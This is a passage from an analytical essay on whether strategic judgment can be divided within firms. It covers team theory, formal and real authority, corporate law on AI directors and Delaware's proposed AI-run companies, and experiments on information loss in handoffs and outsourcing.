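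In *Teaching Students How to Make Strategic Choices*, Rivkin recommends that executives compare whole bundles of decisions. His example is the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which wanted to become a major seller of beauty products in the late 1990s, but its only skin care brand, Oil of Olay, was cheap and had aging customers. A team of executives worked out five options in detail, including buying a brand such as Nivea, moving Olay into department stores, and creating a more prestigious Olay to sell in ordinary shops.

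For each option, the team wrote down what would have to be true about shoppers, retailers, rivals and the company, then tested the conditions it doubted most. In one test of prices for the new Olay, the product sold well to ordinary shoppers at $12.99 but did not interest people who bought prestige brands. At $15.99 demand fell sharply. At $18.99 it shot up, because prestige shoppers took the product seriously and ordinary shoppers assumed it must be better than its neighbors on the shelf. A manager who raised the price in $3 steps and turned back when sales fell would never have tried $18.99.

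Once the team had described the options, it could hand out much of the work. Someone can run a price test without knowing whether the company is good at packaging. But a pricing department would have had no reason to try $18.99 for a down-market cream unless someone had already imagined the new product, the special displays and the retailers' cooperation. The tests did not settle the choice either. Rivkin writes that analyses rarely point clearly to one option, so leaders have to weigh what the market offers against what the company can carry out. His account describes a success and draws on an article co-written by A.G. Lafley, a former head of Procter & Gamble. Even so, it limits the need for a wide view to imagining the options and choosing among them, and a team from different parts of the company provided that view.

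### What missing context costs

Landscapes show that limited context can mislead a firm, but they don't show how much another piece of context is worth. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in a 1972 book, can measure that value. It assumes that members of an organization want the same result but know different things.

Suppose two managers set the price of the same product in two countries. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be how far each manager sets the price above or below its usual level, and let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be how far local conditions call for. The firm loses money if a price does not suit its country. It also loses money if the two prices differ, because dealers buy in the cheaper country and resell in the other. The managers want to minimize

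(*a*₁ − *θ*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *θ*₂)² + *δ*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

where *δ* measures how costly it is for the prices to differ, and so how interdependent the decisions are. The conditions *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1.

If each manager sees only her own conditions, her best guess is that the other price will be at its usual level. The first manager therefore minimizes (*a*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δa*₁², and her best choice is *a*₁ = *θ*₁/(1 + *δ*). When *δ* is 4, she moves her price only a fifth of the way toward what her own country needs, because a larger move could take it too far from the price she can't see. The expected loss is 2*δ*/(1 + *δ*).

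If both managers see both conditions, the first chooses *a*₁ = [(1 + *δ*)*θ*₁ + *δθ*₂]/(1 + 2*δ*), and the second uses the same formula with the conditions swapped. Each price now reflects both countries, and the expected loss falls to 2*δ*/(1 + 2*δ*).

| *δ* | Expected loss if each sees only her own conditions | Expected loss if both see both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
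| 4 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Seeing the other country's conditions reduces the loss by 8% when *δ* is 0.1, by a third when it is 1 and by 44% when it is 4. The reduction never exceeds half, however large *δ* becomes. When *δ* is small, the extra loss from not seeing those conditions is roughly 2*δ*², so halving a weak interdependence cuts that extra loss to about a quarter. This supports putting departmental boundaries where interactions are weak, as in Simon's near-decomposable systems.

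The managers could also avoid any mismatch by always charging the usual price. This fixed plan has an expected loss of 2 whatever *δ* is. When *δ* is 4, managers who act only on their own information improve on it by only 0.4. If local conditions never changed, the fixed plan would have no loss. *Adaptive Organizations* makes the same connection in a richer model, where specialists have to communicate because they are adapting to local information. A firm that only follows a routine can coordinate its specialists with a rule book.

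Team theory supports giving people more context when their decisions are strongly interdependent. But the only context missing in this example is one number from each manager, which a phone call would supply. The theory gives no reason for one person to make the decisions unless information is lost when people pass it on.

### What summaries leave out

In 2003 the economist Dimitri Vayanos modeled hierarchies that lose information as it moves up. In his model, an organization builds a portfolio of risky investments. Each person combines the investments he has studied with the portfolios his subordinates send him, but he cannot see everything that went into those portfolios. The subordinates' decisions also interact, because whether an investment is too risky depends on what else the organization holds.

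In a simple example, shares in an oil company will gain 10 if the oil price rises and lose 6 if it falls, while shares in an airline will lose 6 if it rises and gain 10 if it falls. An energy analyst and a transport analyst each have instructions to reject anything that could lose more than 5. Both correctly reject the shares they studied, so their boss never hears about either, even though owning both would have gained 4 whether the oil price rose or fell.

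In Vayanos's model, the best hierarchy is typically a chain in which each person has one subordinate. Someone in a chain can adapt his own choices to the one package his subordinate sends him, whereas the head of a wide hierarchy has to combine several packages whose makers knew nothing about one another. Skill also matters most at the top of the chain, which fits the view that the hardest judgments collect there. However, few real companies are organized as a single chain.

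In the oil example, if the analysts reported how each investment responds to the oil price, their boss would find the pair at once. But she would first have to know to ask about the oil price. A standard report can deal with interactions that people expect, but it is much less useful for ones that nobody has noticed yet.

### When managers can coordinate themselves

Messages also lose information when the people who send them have something to gain. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When does coordination require centralization*, show that this can be a reason to leave decisions with divisions instead of moving them to the top. They note that many firms centralize when they need more coordination, but that many managers have argued divisions can coordinate well on their own if they can talk to each other.

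In their model, division managers know their own local conditions, care more about their own division than about the other, and can say whatever they like. The firm can let head office make both decisions after hearing from the managers, or let the managers talk to each other and then decide for themselves.

Suppose that each manager in the two-country example now cares only about how well the price suits her own country and about half of the loss from the difference between the two prices. Conditions in the first country call for a price 3 above the usual one, conditions in the second call for the usual price, and *δ* is 1. If the first manager tells head office the truth, it sets prices of 2 and 1 above the usual level, and her own loss is 1.5. If she reports 4 instead and head office believes her, it sets prices of 2.67 and 1.33 above the usual level. Her loss falls to 1, but the firm's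 loss rises from 3 to 3.67.

When *δ* is 4, her best report is 5. Head office cares more about keeping the prices close, so it compromises more, and she has to exaggerate more to get her way. A sensible head office will discount what it hears, and the reports become vague. So a stronger need for coordination makes reports to head office less informative.

Between the managers, by contrast, the first manager needs to exaggerate less when the second already wants more to match her. To get him to match her price of 3, she has to claim that her conditions call for 12 when *δ* is 1, but only 7.5 when *δ* is 4. She still has more reason to mislead him than to mislead head office. But when the managers decide for themselves, each knows their own country's conditions exactly and has distorted information only about the other country, whereas head office has distorted information about both.

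Alonso and colleagues prove that leaving decisions to division managers works better than making them at head office if the managers' interests are aligned closely enough, however important coordination is. Head office does better when coordination matters a lot and the managers mostly look after their own divisions. Firms can change those interests, for instance by basing bonuses less on a division's own profit. In *Technology strategy, governance structure and interdivisional coordination* (1995), Argyres gives examples of firms that combined weaker divisional incentives with central control when their divisions had much to gain from agreeing on technical standards.

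This seriously weakens the argument that one person must make these decisions because they must fit together. It does less against the claim that somebody needs a wide view, because the managers in this model already know that their prices interact, how strongly, and which single number the other one lacks. The executives at Procter & Gamble, by contrast, had to find out which numbers were relevant.

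### Judgments that are hard to split

Interdependence by itself is therefore not enough to make a judgment resist splitting. The theories give better reasons to expect trouble with these kinds of work:

- Thinking up combinations of changes that pay off only together. People who each look after one part will reject their share of the combination, as the product manager and the plant manager did, and nobody will ask them to evaluate the rest.
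- Balancing departments when the best choice in each depends heavily on the others, conditions keep changing, and a few figures can't describe those conditions. If they can, the departments may only need to talk.
- Noticing an interaction that the usual reports leave out. Someone has to see enough detail from both sides, as the boss of the two analysts did not.
- Weighing claims from managers who each gain by exaggerating. It helps to know both businesses well enough to tell when a number is implausible, although changing the managers' incentives may work better.
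- Deciding how to group the work in the first place. A company that puts engines and bodies under different managers has made every later change to its trucks harder, and neither manager is in a good position to see it.
- Choosing among complete options after the tests have come back mixed. This looks like the clearest case of integrative judgment, but people might still do it better by scoring each attribute separately and adding up the scores.

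## The case that what stays is authority

After Procter & Gamble had tested its options for Olay, somebody still had to pick one. If authority is what stays at the top, that choice would still be the chief executive's to make and answer for, even if a deputy, a consultant or an AI system knew far more about skin cream.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, but the board may be dominated by top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A superior who knows little about a proposal may do best to approve it, because she would probably pick something worse herself.

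In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody picks blindly. Each can make an effort to learn about the projects, and learns either everything or nothing. When the boss has formal authority, she picks her favorite if she has learned about the projects. If only the subordinate has learned about them, he proposes his favorite and she approves it.

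Suppose a firm would earn 10 from its head's favorite project and 8 from a division manager's favorite. The manager values his own favorite at 1, perhaps because it would help his career, and the head's at 0.5. The head has a 50% chance of learning about the projects. The manager chooses his own chance of learning about them, *e*, which lowers his payoff by *e*²/2, so each further increase in *e* lowers it by more than the last.

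If the head keeps the right to decide, what the manager learns matters only in the half of cases where the head has learned nothing. Learning is therefore worth 0.5 to the manager on average, so he chooses *e* = 0.5. The firm's expected profit is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 7.

If she gives him the right to decide, he can always act on what he learns. When he learns nothing, he follows her suggestion if she has one, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to him on average. Learning is now worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to him, so he raises *e* to 0.75. Expected profit is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.25. The firm gets its best project less often, but the chance that nobody knows what to do falls from 25% to 12.5%.

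| Head's chance of learning | Manager's chance if she decides | Profit if she decides | Manager's chance if he decides | Profit if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 7.12 | 90% | 7.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.00 | 75% | 7.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.32 | 60% | 8.00 |

When the head keeps control, the firm earns less if she learns about the projects half the time than if she learns about them a fifth of the time, because the manager makes less effort. She should keep control only when she is very likely to be well informed. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that firms will keep decisions at the top in the areas they know best from experience.

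They also observe that head offices have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, while divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing. They explain this by arguing that a division manager has little reason to care about harm to other divisions. He would have little reason to care even if he understood the harm perfectly, so the pattern isn't evidence that head office knows more than the divisions. They consider these predictions realistic but say only more thorough studies could confirm them.

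Real authority can also shift to subordinates while their boss keeps formal authority. A boss with too many subordinates has little time to investigate each proposal, and even less when a decision is urgent. Subordinates whose aims differ from hers may also withhold information she could use to overrule them.

Unlike the manager, an AI system might investigate just as hard when people could overrule it. The firm would then lose less by keeping formal authority with people. For example, if the manager's chance of learning were 75% either way, the firm would earn 8 with the head in control and 7.25 without. This favors leaving the right to decide with people. But if the head rarely learned anything herself, the system would have most of the real authority.

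### What the brief leaves out

The head could avoid this problem if she could write down in advance which project to choose in every situation. Aghion and Tirole assume that she can't, so the contract can only settle who will decide. Economists call such a contract *incomplete*. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore had earlier used this idea to explain why ownership matters. The owner of an asset may decide how to use it in situations that no contract covers.

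Suppose the head tells a plant manager to build a flexible plant for $40 million by June. Halfway through, the machine supplier goes bankrupt and a competitor offers to sell a finished plant for $45 million. A longer brief might have covered the bankruptcy, but it would have missed the competitor's offer. A rule that lets the manager spend up to $42 million without asking wouldn't cover the offer either, because the price is above the limit.

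Someone therefore needs the right to decide matters the brief left out. It doesn't follow that this should be the chief executive, since the firm could give the right to the plant manager, who may be the best informed. It also doesn't follow that the decision-maker must be human.

### When people disagree about what will work

Firms rarely let the smartest available analyst set their strategy. *Strategy and the Strategist* (Van den Steen, 2013), a companion to his formal theory of strategy, explains this by open disagreement. Two people can study the same evidence, interpret it differently, and still disagree after discussing it. Such disagreement is common in strategy, where it may take years to find out who was right.

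As in his original game, a strategist announces a few choices and other people fit theirs to them, but the announcement binds nobody. Suppose the plant manager gains 10 if he builds a plant that fits the product, nothing if he tries to fit it and guesses wrong, and 6 if he ignores the product and builds the plant he likes best. If the head of the firm, who controls the product, announces that it will be custom, he believes her and builds a plant to fit. If a consultant announces it, he has to guess whether the head will agree. If he thinks the chance is 50%, fitting the plant to a custom product is worth 5 to him on average, so he builds the plant he likes. He has to think the chance is at least 60% before following the consultant is worthwhile, however good the consultant's analysis is.

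An outsider may therefore propose a strategy that she considers second-best, because it rests on less controversial choices. Van den Steen writes that consulting firms, in his experience, explicitly recognize this trade-off. In his model, an outsider's strategy is worthless if people are certain to disagree about every decision, and as good as an insider's if they are certain to agree. An owner who makes none of the decisions does best to let the person who controls the most important decision develop the strategy, even if the owner would prefer a different one.

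The strategist's background also affects the strategy. A chief executive from marketing may build it around marketing decisions, because she is most confident about those, and expect production to adapt. Van den Steen shows that two strategists who agree about every individual decision can still arrive at different strategies if they are confident about different decisions.

This gives the chief executive's authority a purpose even when somebody else is better informed. An AI system with an excellent strategy would be in the consultant's position for as long as people expected the chief executive to reject the strategy. But she can adopt a strategy she didn't think of, as long as she believes in it enough for others to expect her to stick to it, and someone else's analysis might convince her.

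### What directors may hand over

Company law is fairly explicit about who must hold authority. Delaware's law is especially important because 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026). The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can hand most of the work to others. They can also give most of the board's powers to a committee of directors, but in companies founded since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts.

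The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must do what they believe is most likely to make the company succeed, while considering the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. The Act gives no formula for weighing these. UK shareholders can remove a director by majority vote whatever the director's contract says, and Delaware shareholders usually have a similar power.

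An AI system can't be a director in Delaware, because the law requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The law's section on officers, such as the chief executive, has no such rule, but its references to their death and resignation suggest that they are also meant to be people.

British companies need only one human director. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the others can be companies or firms, as long as they are legal persons, which an AI system is not. Parliament passed a general ban on non-human directors in 2015, but the law firm Gateley notes that the government has yet to bring it into force. Companies House's plan *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, updated in August 2026, still lists limits on corporate directors as a future change, with no date. For now, a company that follows an AI system's advice on everything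 could apparently sit on a British board beside one human director.

Zhaoyi Li argues that an AI agent could effectively make decisions in corporate governance much as a human does, and Heminway praises the argument in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026). Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would run, with no directors, managers or employees. Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). The state announced the draft bill in June 2026, and legislators return in January 2027. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

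The bill would still leave people with a good deal of authority. Fasken explains that each company would need an owner, either a person or another company, to provide its capital. The owner would normally have limited liability, but could lose that protection by leaving the company with too little capital or using it for fraud. The duty to answer for decisions would largely become a duty to provide enough money to cover the damage. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could take part in the trial. Each company would have to build limits on its activities into the AI system before it started work, and the system would have to check its plans against them.

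### Authority without understanding

A board adds little by approving proposals it can't assess. Suppose the head in the earlier example never learns anything about the projects. She approves whatever the manager proposes, and he works as hard as if he had the right to decide, so the firm earns 8 whichever of them has formal authority.

Some boards may be close to this. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) points out that directors work part-time and rely heavily on the information they receive. AI could help them ask better questions, but it could also let them skip reading their board papers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use AI to summarize those papers and to challenge management, often without a formal policy.

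An Australian court considered directors' use of AI in a 2026 case about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment. According to Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, the court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through board papers, but objected to them relying privately on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. It also said that technology cannot replace judgment. Neely cautions that the court did not hold a board liable for using a summary tool.

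One reply from people who think authority matters is that a boss can use her authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the projects a subordinate could propose would lose the firm money. A boss who knows nothing about the projects can still refuse to approve any of them until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't the losing one. She doesn't need to understand the whole business, but he must be able to give her evidence she can check.

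Liability also gives the person in charge a reason to find things out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss investigates more when she has more at stake, which suggests that a director who might have to pay for a bad decision will read the board papers more carefully. Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts presumably weakens this effect.

Dismissing someone requires even less knowledge. Shareholders who can't judge an acquisition in advance may notice three years later that the company has lost half its value. Aghion and Tirole compare this kind of control to impeachment, since the person in charge can act without approval but may lose the job. It works best when results come quickly and the damage is reversible, which is often not the case with strategic decisions. Dismissal may also work differently on AI. Jain argues in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*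 that India's law on directors' duties has always worked by holding a natural person accountable for their state of mind. An owner can replace an AI system, but the threat of replacement may not deter it as the threat of dismissal deters a person.

The argument from legitimacy is that people may be readier to accept a decision if they, or a process they trust, chose the person making it and can remove that person. It doesn't depend on the person in charge knowing anything special. When a firm has to choose between closing a factory and cutting its dividend, workers and shareholders may agree on all the facts and still want different things, so more information wouldn't settle the disagreement.

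### What would stay with people

Jørgensen reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions people should continue to lead. If authority stays with people, they would still choose the firm's aims and settle conflicts between groups that want different things, even if an AI system had more knowledge than they did. They would decide how much the system may do without approval, rule on cases its instructions didn't cover, and replace it if it performed badly. They would also approve mergers, commit the firm publicly to controversial strategies, and answer to courts, shareholders and staff when things went wrong. The system could value the acquisitions, develop the options and recommend one, and people would usually follow its recommendation.

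Some of these tasks need much more context than others. An owner might need only a few figures to replace the system after a terrible year. But to decide whether the $45 million plant is a good substitute for the planned one, she would need to know much of what the plant manager knows, or trust someone who does. If her approval is meant to improve that decision, and not just show who is responsible for it, she still has to make an integrative judgment.

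## How much is lost when people pass work on in writing

An owner deciding on the $45 million plant could ask the plant manager to write down everything that matters. If a good memo can give her his context, she can decide without him, and the same approach should work for much of what executives do. Otherwise, she needs him to take part in the decision, or she needs several years in his job. Researchers have measured how well people do with what somebody else wrote down, though mostly on tasks much smaller than buying a plant.

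### Ten minutes each

In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran a programming relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical problem that needed both insight and a working program, then left notes and code for the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. The 103 programmers who took part started 40 problems, and more than five people worked in turn on 25 of them. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four problems.

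This poor result is hard to interpret. Spread over 40 problems, 48 hours is only 72 minutes each, and some problems got far more than their share, so many were probably abandoned before even a good programmer would have finished. Ought had no comparison group of people working alone on the same problems, and the players had no practice at relays. The organizers could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault, so they concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

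The players' difficulties are more informative than the score. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took his whole ten minutes. He made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task, such as writing a fast check for whether a number is prime, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem. On another problem, a chain of 41 players never corrected a mistake in a single line of code, which a player could find only by understanding both the problem and the program.

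A clear next step is a subtask that someone can do with limited context, but whoever wrote it needed more context than the person who carried it out. The relay therefore still required understanding, but one player's understanding could save the next player time.

Part of the loss came from the short turns. Suppose a job takes an hour of work, and each person needs six minutes to catch up before starting. One person working alone finishes in 66 minutes. With ten-minute turns, each player has four minutes left for work, so the job takes 15 turns, or 150 minutes. With one-hour turns, it takes 72 minutes. If catching up takes ten minutes, the ten-minute relay never finishes, however many people join it. Executives usually have months or years in a job, so catching up takes a smaller share of their time. A specialist who gets an afternoon to comment on an acquisition is in a position closer to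 that of the relay players.

### Notes that improve and notes that don't

Written notes did much better in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021). The experiment's 80 participants formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, then edited the previous player's message and passed it on. Players' pay depended partly on how well the next person did.

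Later players won more levels and needed fewer moves. Per life used, the chains learned about as fast as people in a separate study who played alone with unlimited lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and the players who did best edited it most. When one player failed badly, the next often recovered, because the good advice was still in the message.

Prystawski (2026), in *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game*, reports the opposite. Individuals who played 40 rounds made increasingly valuable items, but chains of four people, who played ten rounds each and passed on messages, did not consistently improve. The difference might be because the game was designed to test abstract knowledge, such as general rules for what to combine, rather than specific facts, such as which object kills you. But the messages also varied a lot in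 helpfulness, so some of the loss came from poor writers rather than the limits of writing.

### Caveats that drop out

A message can also keep its main point but lose the information a decision-maker needs to use it. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) tested this in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message to pass it on. They earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. The experiments varied whether the forecast was high or low and whether the speaker sounded well informed or unsure.

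Passing the forecast on removed 34% of its effect on what listeners thought it predicted, and 91% of its effect on how reliable they thought it was. If a second handoff lost the same shares, 44% of the effect on the perceived prediction would remain, and less than 1% of the effect on perceived reliability. Only about a third of the messages mentioned reliability. The results were similar when the original forecasts gave explicit percentages. In Graeber, Noy and Roth's 2026 version of the study, the loss also made decisions based on the messages considerably less efficient.

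When asked, the speakers could report how reliable the forecast was, and they considered its reliability as important as the forecast itself, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen, the messages no longer lost more information about reliability than about the forecast. These messages were spoken, and writers have more time to notice an omission, but something similar happened to the US intelligence report on Iraqi weapons in 2002. According to a later review that Graeber and colleagues cite, its executive summary left out several qualifiers, and its conclusions became more definite as drafts moved up the hierarchy.

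An executive who gets a recommendation without its caveats can't tell which parts to question. An easy remedy would be to add a line to every brief saying how sure its writers are and why.

### Facts in separate heads

People also fail to pass on what they know when they are in the same room. In a *hidden profile*, each group member's facts favor the wrong option, although the group's combined facts favor the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three people, seven facts in favor of option A and four in favor of option B. Each person knows all four facts for B but only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that nobody else does. Everyone therefore starts out preferring B by four to three, but if they pooled their facts, they would prefer A by seven to four.

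In one experiment, groups of four students met to choose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points, with no overlap, so the group had all eight among them. Discussion in these groups mostly confirmed what people already thought, and they tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support beforehand.

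Later reviews found the same pattern across many studies. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew. Groups whose members had the least knowledge in common shared less, although they had the most to gain from sharing. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes another review, of 65 studies, in which the amount of unshared information that groups brought up correlated at 0.56 with the quality of their decisions.

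None of these facts was hard to write down, and the students could have put their pages side by side and counted. The order of discussion also matters. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the right answer if they exchanged facts before opinions, compared with 7% if they exchanged opinions first. This is a reason to be wary of memos that open with the recommendation, though busy executives often prefer them.

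Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared every fact, because people give more weight to facts that support their first preference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, removed the faulty group processes from the task and found that groups did better but still missed some answers. A single executive who hears the facts one at a time can also get attached to an early preference, so this bias doesn't show that the work can't be split.

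Many of these experiments may make groups look worse than management teams are. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when members had different clues. The strangers tended to add up opinions, whereas people who knew each other pooled information.

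### Sticky information

In a 1994 article, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, called information *sticky* if it costs a lot to move it to where it is needed in a form the recipient can use. Stickiness depends on the recipient as well as the information. A two-page memo on the flexible plant might be enough for another plant manager but nearly useless to a banker.

Von Hippel argued that problem-solving tends to move to wherever the sticky information is. If two places hold some of it, the work may go back and forth between them, or firms may divide the problem so that each part needs sticky information from only one place. Makers of custom computer chips did this by giving customers design tools. Customers, who knew what the chip had to do, could then design it without learning how to manufacture it, and the manufacturers didn't have to learn the customers' business. This supports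 the case for splitting work, because a firm can sometimes leave context where it is and move the boundary between tasks. Moving the boundary is harder for the head of the firm and the plant manager, because choosing a plant takes both her feel for customers and his feel for machinery.

One reason for stickiness is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts two explanations for this. The first is that there are too many conditions to list. The physics of riding a bicycle can be written down, for instance, but nobody can calculate fast enough to ride by it. The second, which the paper favors, is that skill isn't made of separate rules, so no list could capture it. The paper points to the decades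 that engineers spent trying to turn experts' knowledge into explicit rules. That history fits either explanation, since the engineers would also have been disappointed if the list were just too long to finish. A reader with unlimited patience could eventually be told everything if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

A successor may not need to be told everything, though. *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (2022) models a practice as 10 to 100 elements that constrain one another. A teacher has to set only 10% to 15% of them for the learner to come close to the whole practice. This resembles Van den Steen's core choices and likewise depends on picking the right elements. Because the result comes from a simulation, the percentages are weak evidence about any real job.

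Much of the knowledge that looks tacit may just be unwritten. *Hivemind* (2026) reports that most of the knowledge people don't share at work goes unshared for reasons other than secrecy, such as being too busy to put it into words. The busy executives Mintzberg described fit this well. Dictating notes for an hour a week might recover some of their context, but nobody will know how much until executives try it and someone else works from the notes.

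### Articles and websites

Studies of crowd work, in which many people do small paid tasks online, more closely resemble a divided organization. The *Knowledge Accelerator*, a 2016 system from Carnegie Mellon University, produced articles answering practical questions, such as how to unclog a drain. Workers found sources, picked out useful passages, grouped them, and wrote and edited sections. Readers generally rated the articles above leading web pages on the same questions, so the workers evidently produced coherent overviews even though none of them had to keep a whole article in mind.

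Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine reached a less hopeful conclusion in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each assigned to build a website by following a planned sequence of tasks. The plan helped the workers coordinate but often stopped them from changing course when the work turned out differently than expected. Retelny and her colleagues argue that complex work always needs such changes, so fixed workflows may never be able to handle it.

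The two results are compatible. A paragraph on plungers is still useful if the paragraph on chemicals changes, while a change to a website's database can break pages that somebody else has finished. The Knowledge Accelerator could also reuse one sequence of steps for many questions. An executive deciding whether to buy a rival has no tested sequence to follow, and may learn halfway through that the question should have been whether to sell their own company.

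### What better notes could not fix

Reminders, shared documents and clear next steps would have prevented many of these losses. Others would remain even with a careful writer and plenty of time because, as with the brief for the flexible plant, nobody can foresee everything the reader will need. A conversation could bring out a missing fact that becomes relevant later, but only if the writer is still available and somebody thinks to ask.

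A writer also can't pass on a pattern that nobody has recognized yet. Suppose a customer delays one order each spring, and a different manager handles the account every year. Each manager sees one late order and sensibly leaves it out of the notes. Someone who stayed for four years would see the pattern, as would a successor who read the complete order book. The loss comes from summarizing too early, so keeping the records would prevent it if someone has time to read them.

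### From puzzles to strategy

Puzzles and articles are imperfect stand-ins for executive decisions because they make handoffs harder in some ways and easier in others. Participants were strangers who worked in ten-minute turns and couldn't ask questions, so handoffs were harder than they are in most firms. But a programming puzzle comes with all its context written down, and the website confirms a correct answer immediately. An executive may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and the relevant facts include what she has noticed about people over a decade.

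Groups seem to share less information when a task has no provable answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which groups discussed a murder mystery, some believing that they had enough evidence to solve it and others that they could only make a judgment. The hypothesis was that people search harder for missing facts if they think a correct answer exists. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's review supports this. Groups shared more when a task had a demonstrably correct answer, and their bias toward facts that everyone knew was stronger on judgment tasks, though only four studies covered judgment tasks. Strategy is mostly a matter of judgment, so executive teams might share information less well than the average laboratory group.

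A better test would have experienced managers run a simulated company, so that researchers could calculate how good each decision was. In the first version, one manager would run the company for all eight quarters, while in the others a new manager would take over every two quarters.

| What a new manager receives | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because one manager stays throughout | The standard for comparison |
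| The complete record of decisions, reports and messages | Any shortfall comes from knowledge outside the record, or from the effort of absorbing it |
| A two-page brief by a writer who can consult the complete record | Any further shortfall comes from shortening it once |
| A two-page brief by a writer who has seen only the last brief and two quarters | Any further shortfall comes from summarizing summaries |
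| The same kind of brief, plus an hour with the previous manager | Any improvement comes from what the writer knew but left out |

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used a similar design to separate these losses in AI agents. A study of managers should also vary the type of company, because otherwise a loss might only mean that new managers need time to settle in. In one type, each department's best choice would not depend on what the other departments chose. In the other, the choices would interact strongly, and some of the interactions would not appear in any standard report.

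The experiment would be expensive because it needs so many managers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions, researchers need about 64 companies in each. One version uses one manager per company and the other four use four, so the total is 64 + 4 × 256 = 1,088 managers, or 2,176 if the experiment includes two kinds of company.

If managers with two-page briefs did as well as the first manager even where the choices interacted strongly, it would be hard to argue that strategic judgment needs one person with the whole picture. If they did worse only in those cases, and the complete record closed the gap, the work would need a lot of context but not a particular person. If they still did worse after ample time to read the complete record, the missing context would be something the first manager had learned but never written down.

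## What firms keep when they outsource

Outsourcing is a rough test of whether work can be done with limited context. A supplier gets a contract and a specification, knows little else about the firm, and often does the work for years. A firm may later take the work back because the supplier lacked context, but it may also do so because the supplier charged too much or had too little incentive to do the work well. Firms also choose what to outsource, so the work they hand out was probably easier to separate. Since few firms outsource the chief executive's job, the best evidence comes from work a level or two below, such as running a company's computing, designing a car or managing an airliner's suppliers.

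### Nine things to keep

In the 1990s, companies such as Xerox and General Dynamics signed huge contracts with outside computing suppliers. In their 1998 *MIT Sloan Management Review* article "Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology", Feeny and Willcocks asked what such a company still needs to do itself. They drew on interviews about the role of the head of information technology (IT) in 61 organizations, a study of 53 people with skills those heads considered crucial, and research on companies that had outsourced. They concluded that a firm can outsource most of the work of building and running its systems but must keep nine capabilities.

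| Capability | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Setting goals for IT that fit the firm's purpose |
| Business systems thinking | Seeing how the parts of the business depend on one another and what technology would let them do differently |
| Relationship building | Helping managers and technical staff understand and trust one another |
| Architecture planning | Designing a technical platform for present and future needs |
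| Making technology work | Fixing urgent problems that no supplier accepts as its own |
| Informed buying | Deciding what to buy, from whom and on what terms |
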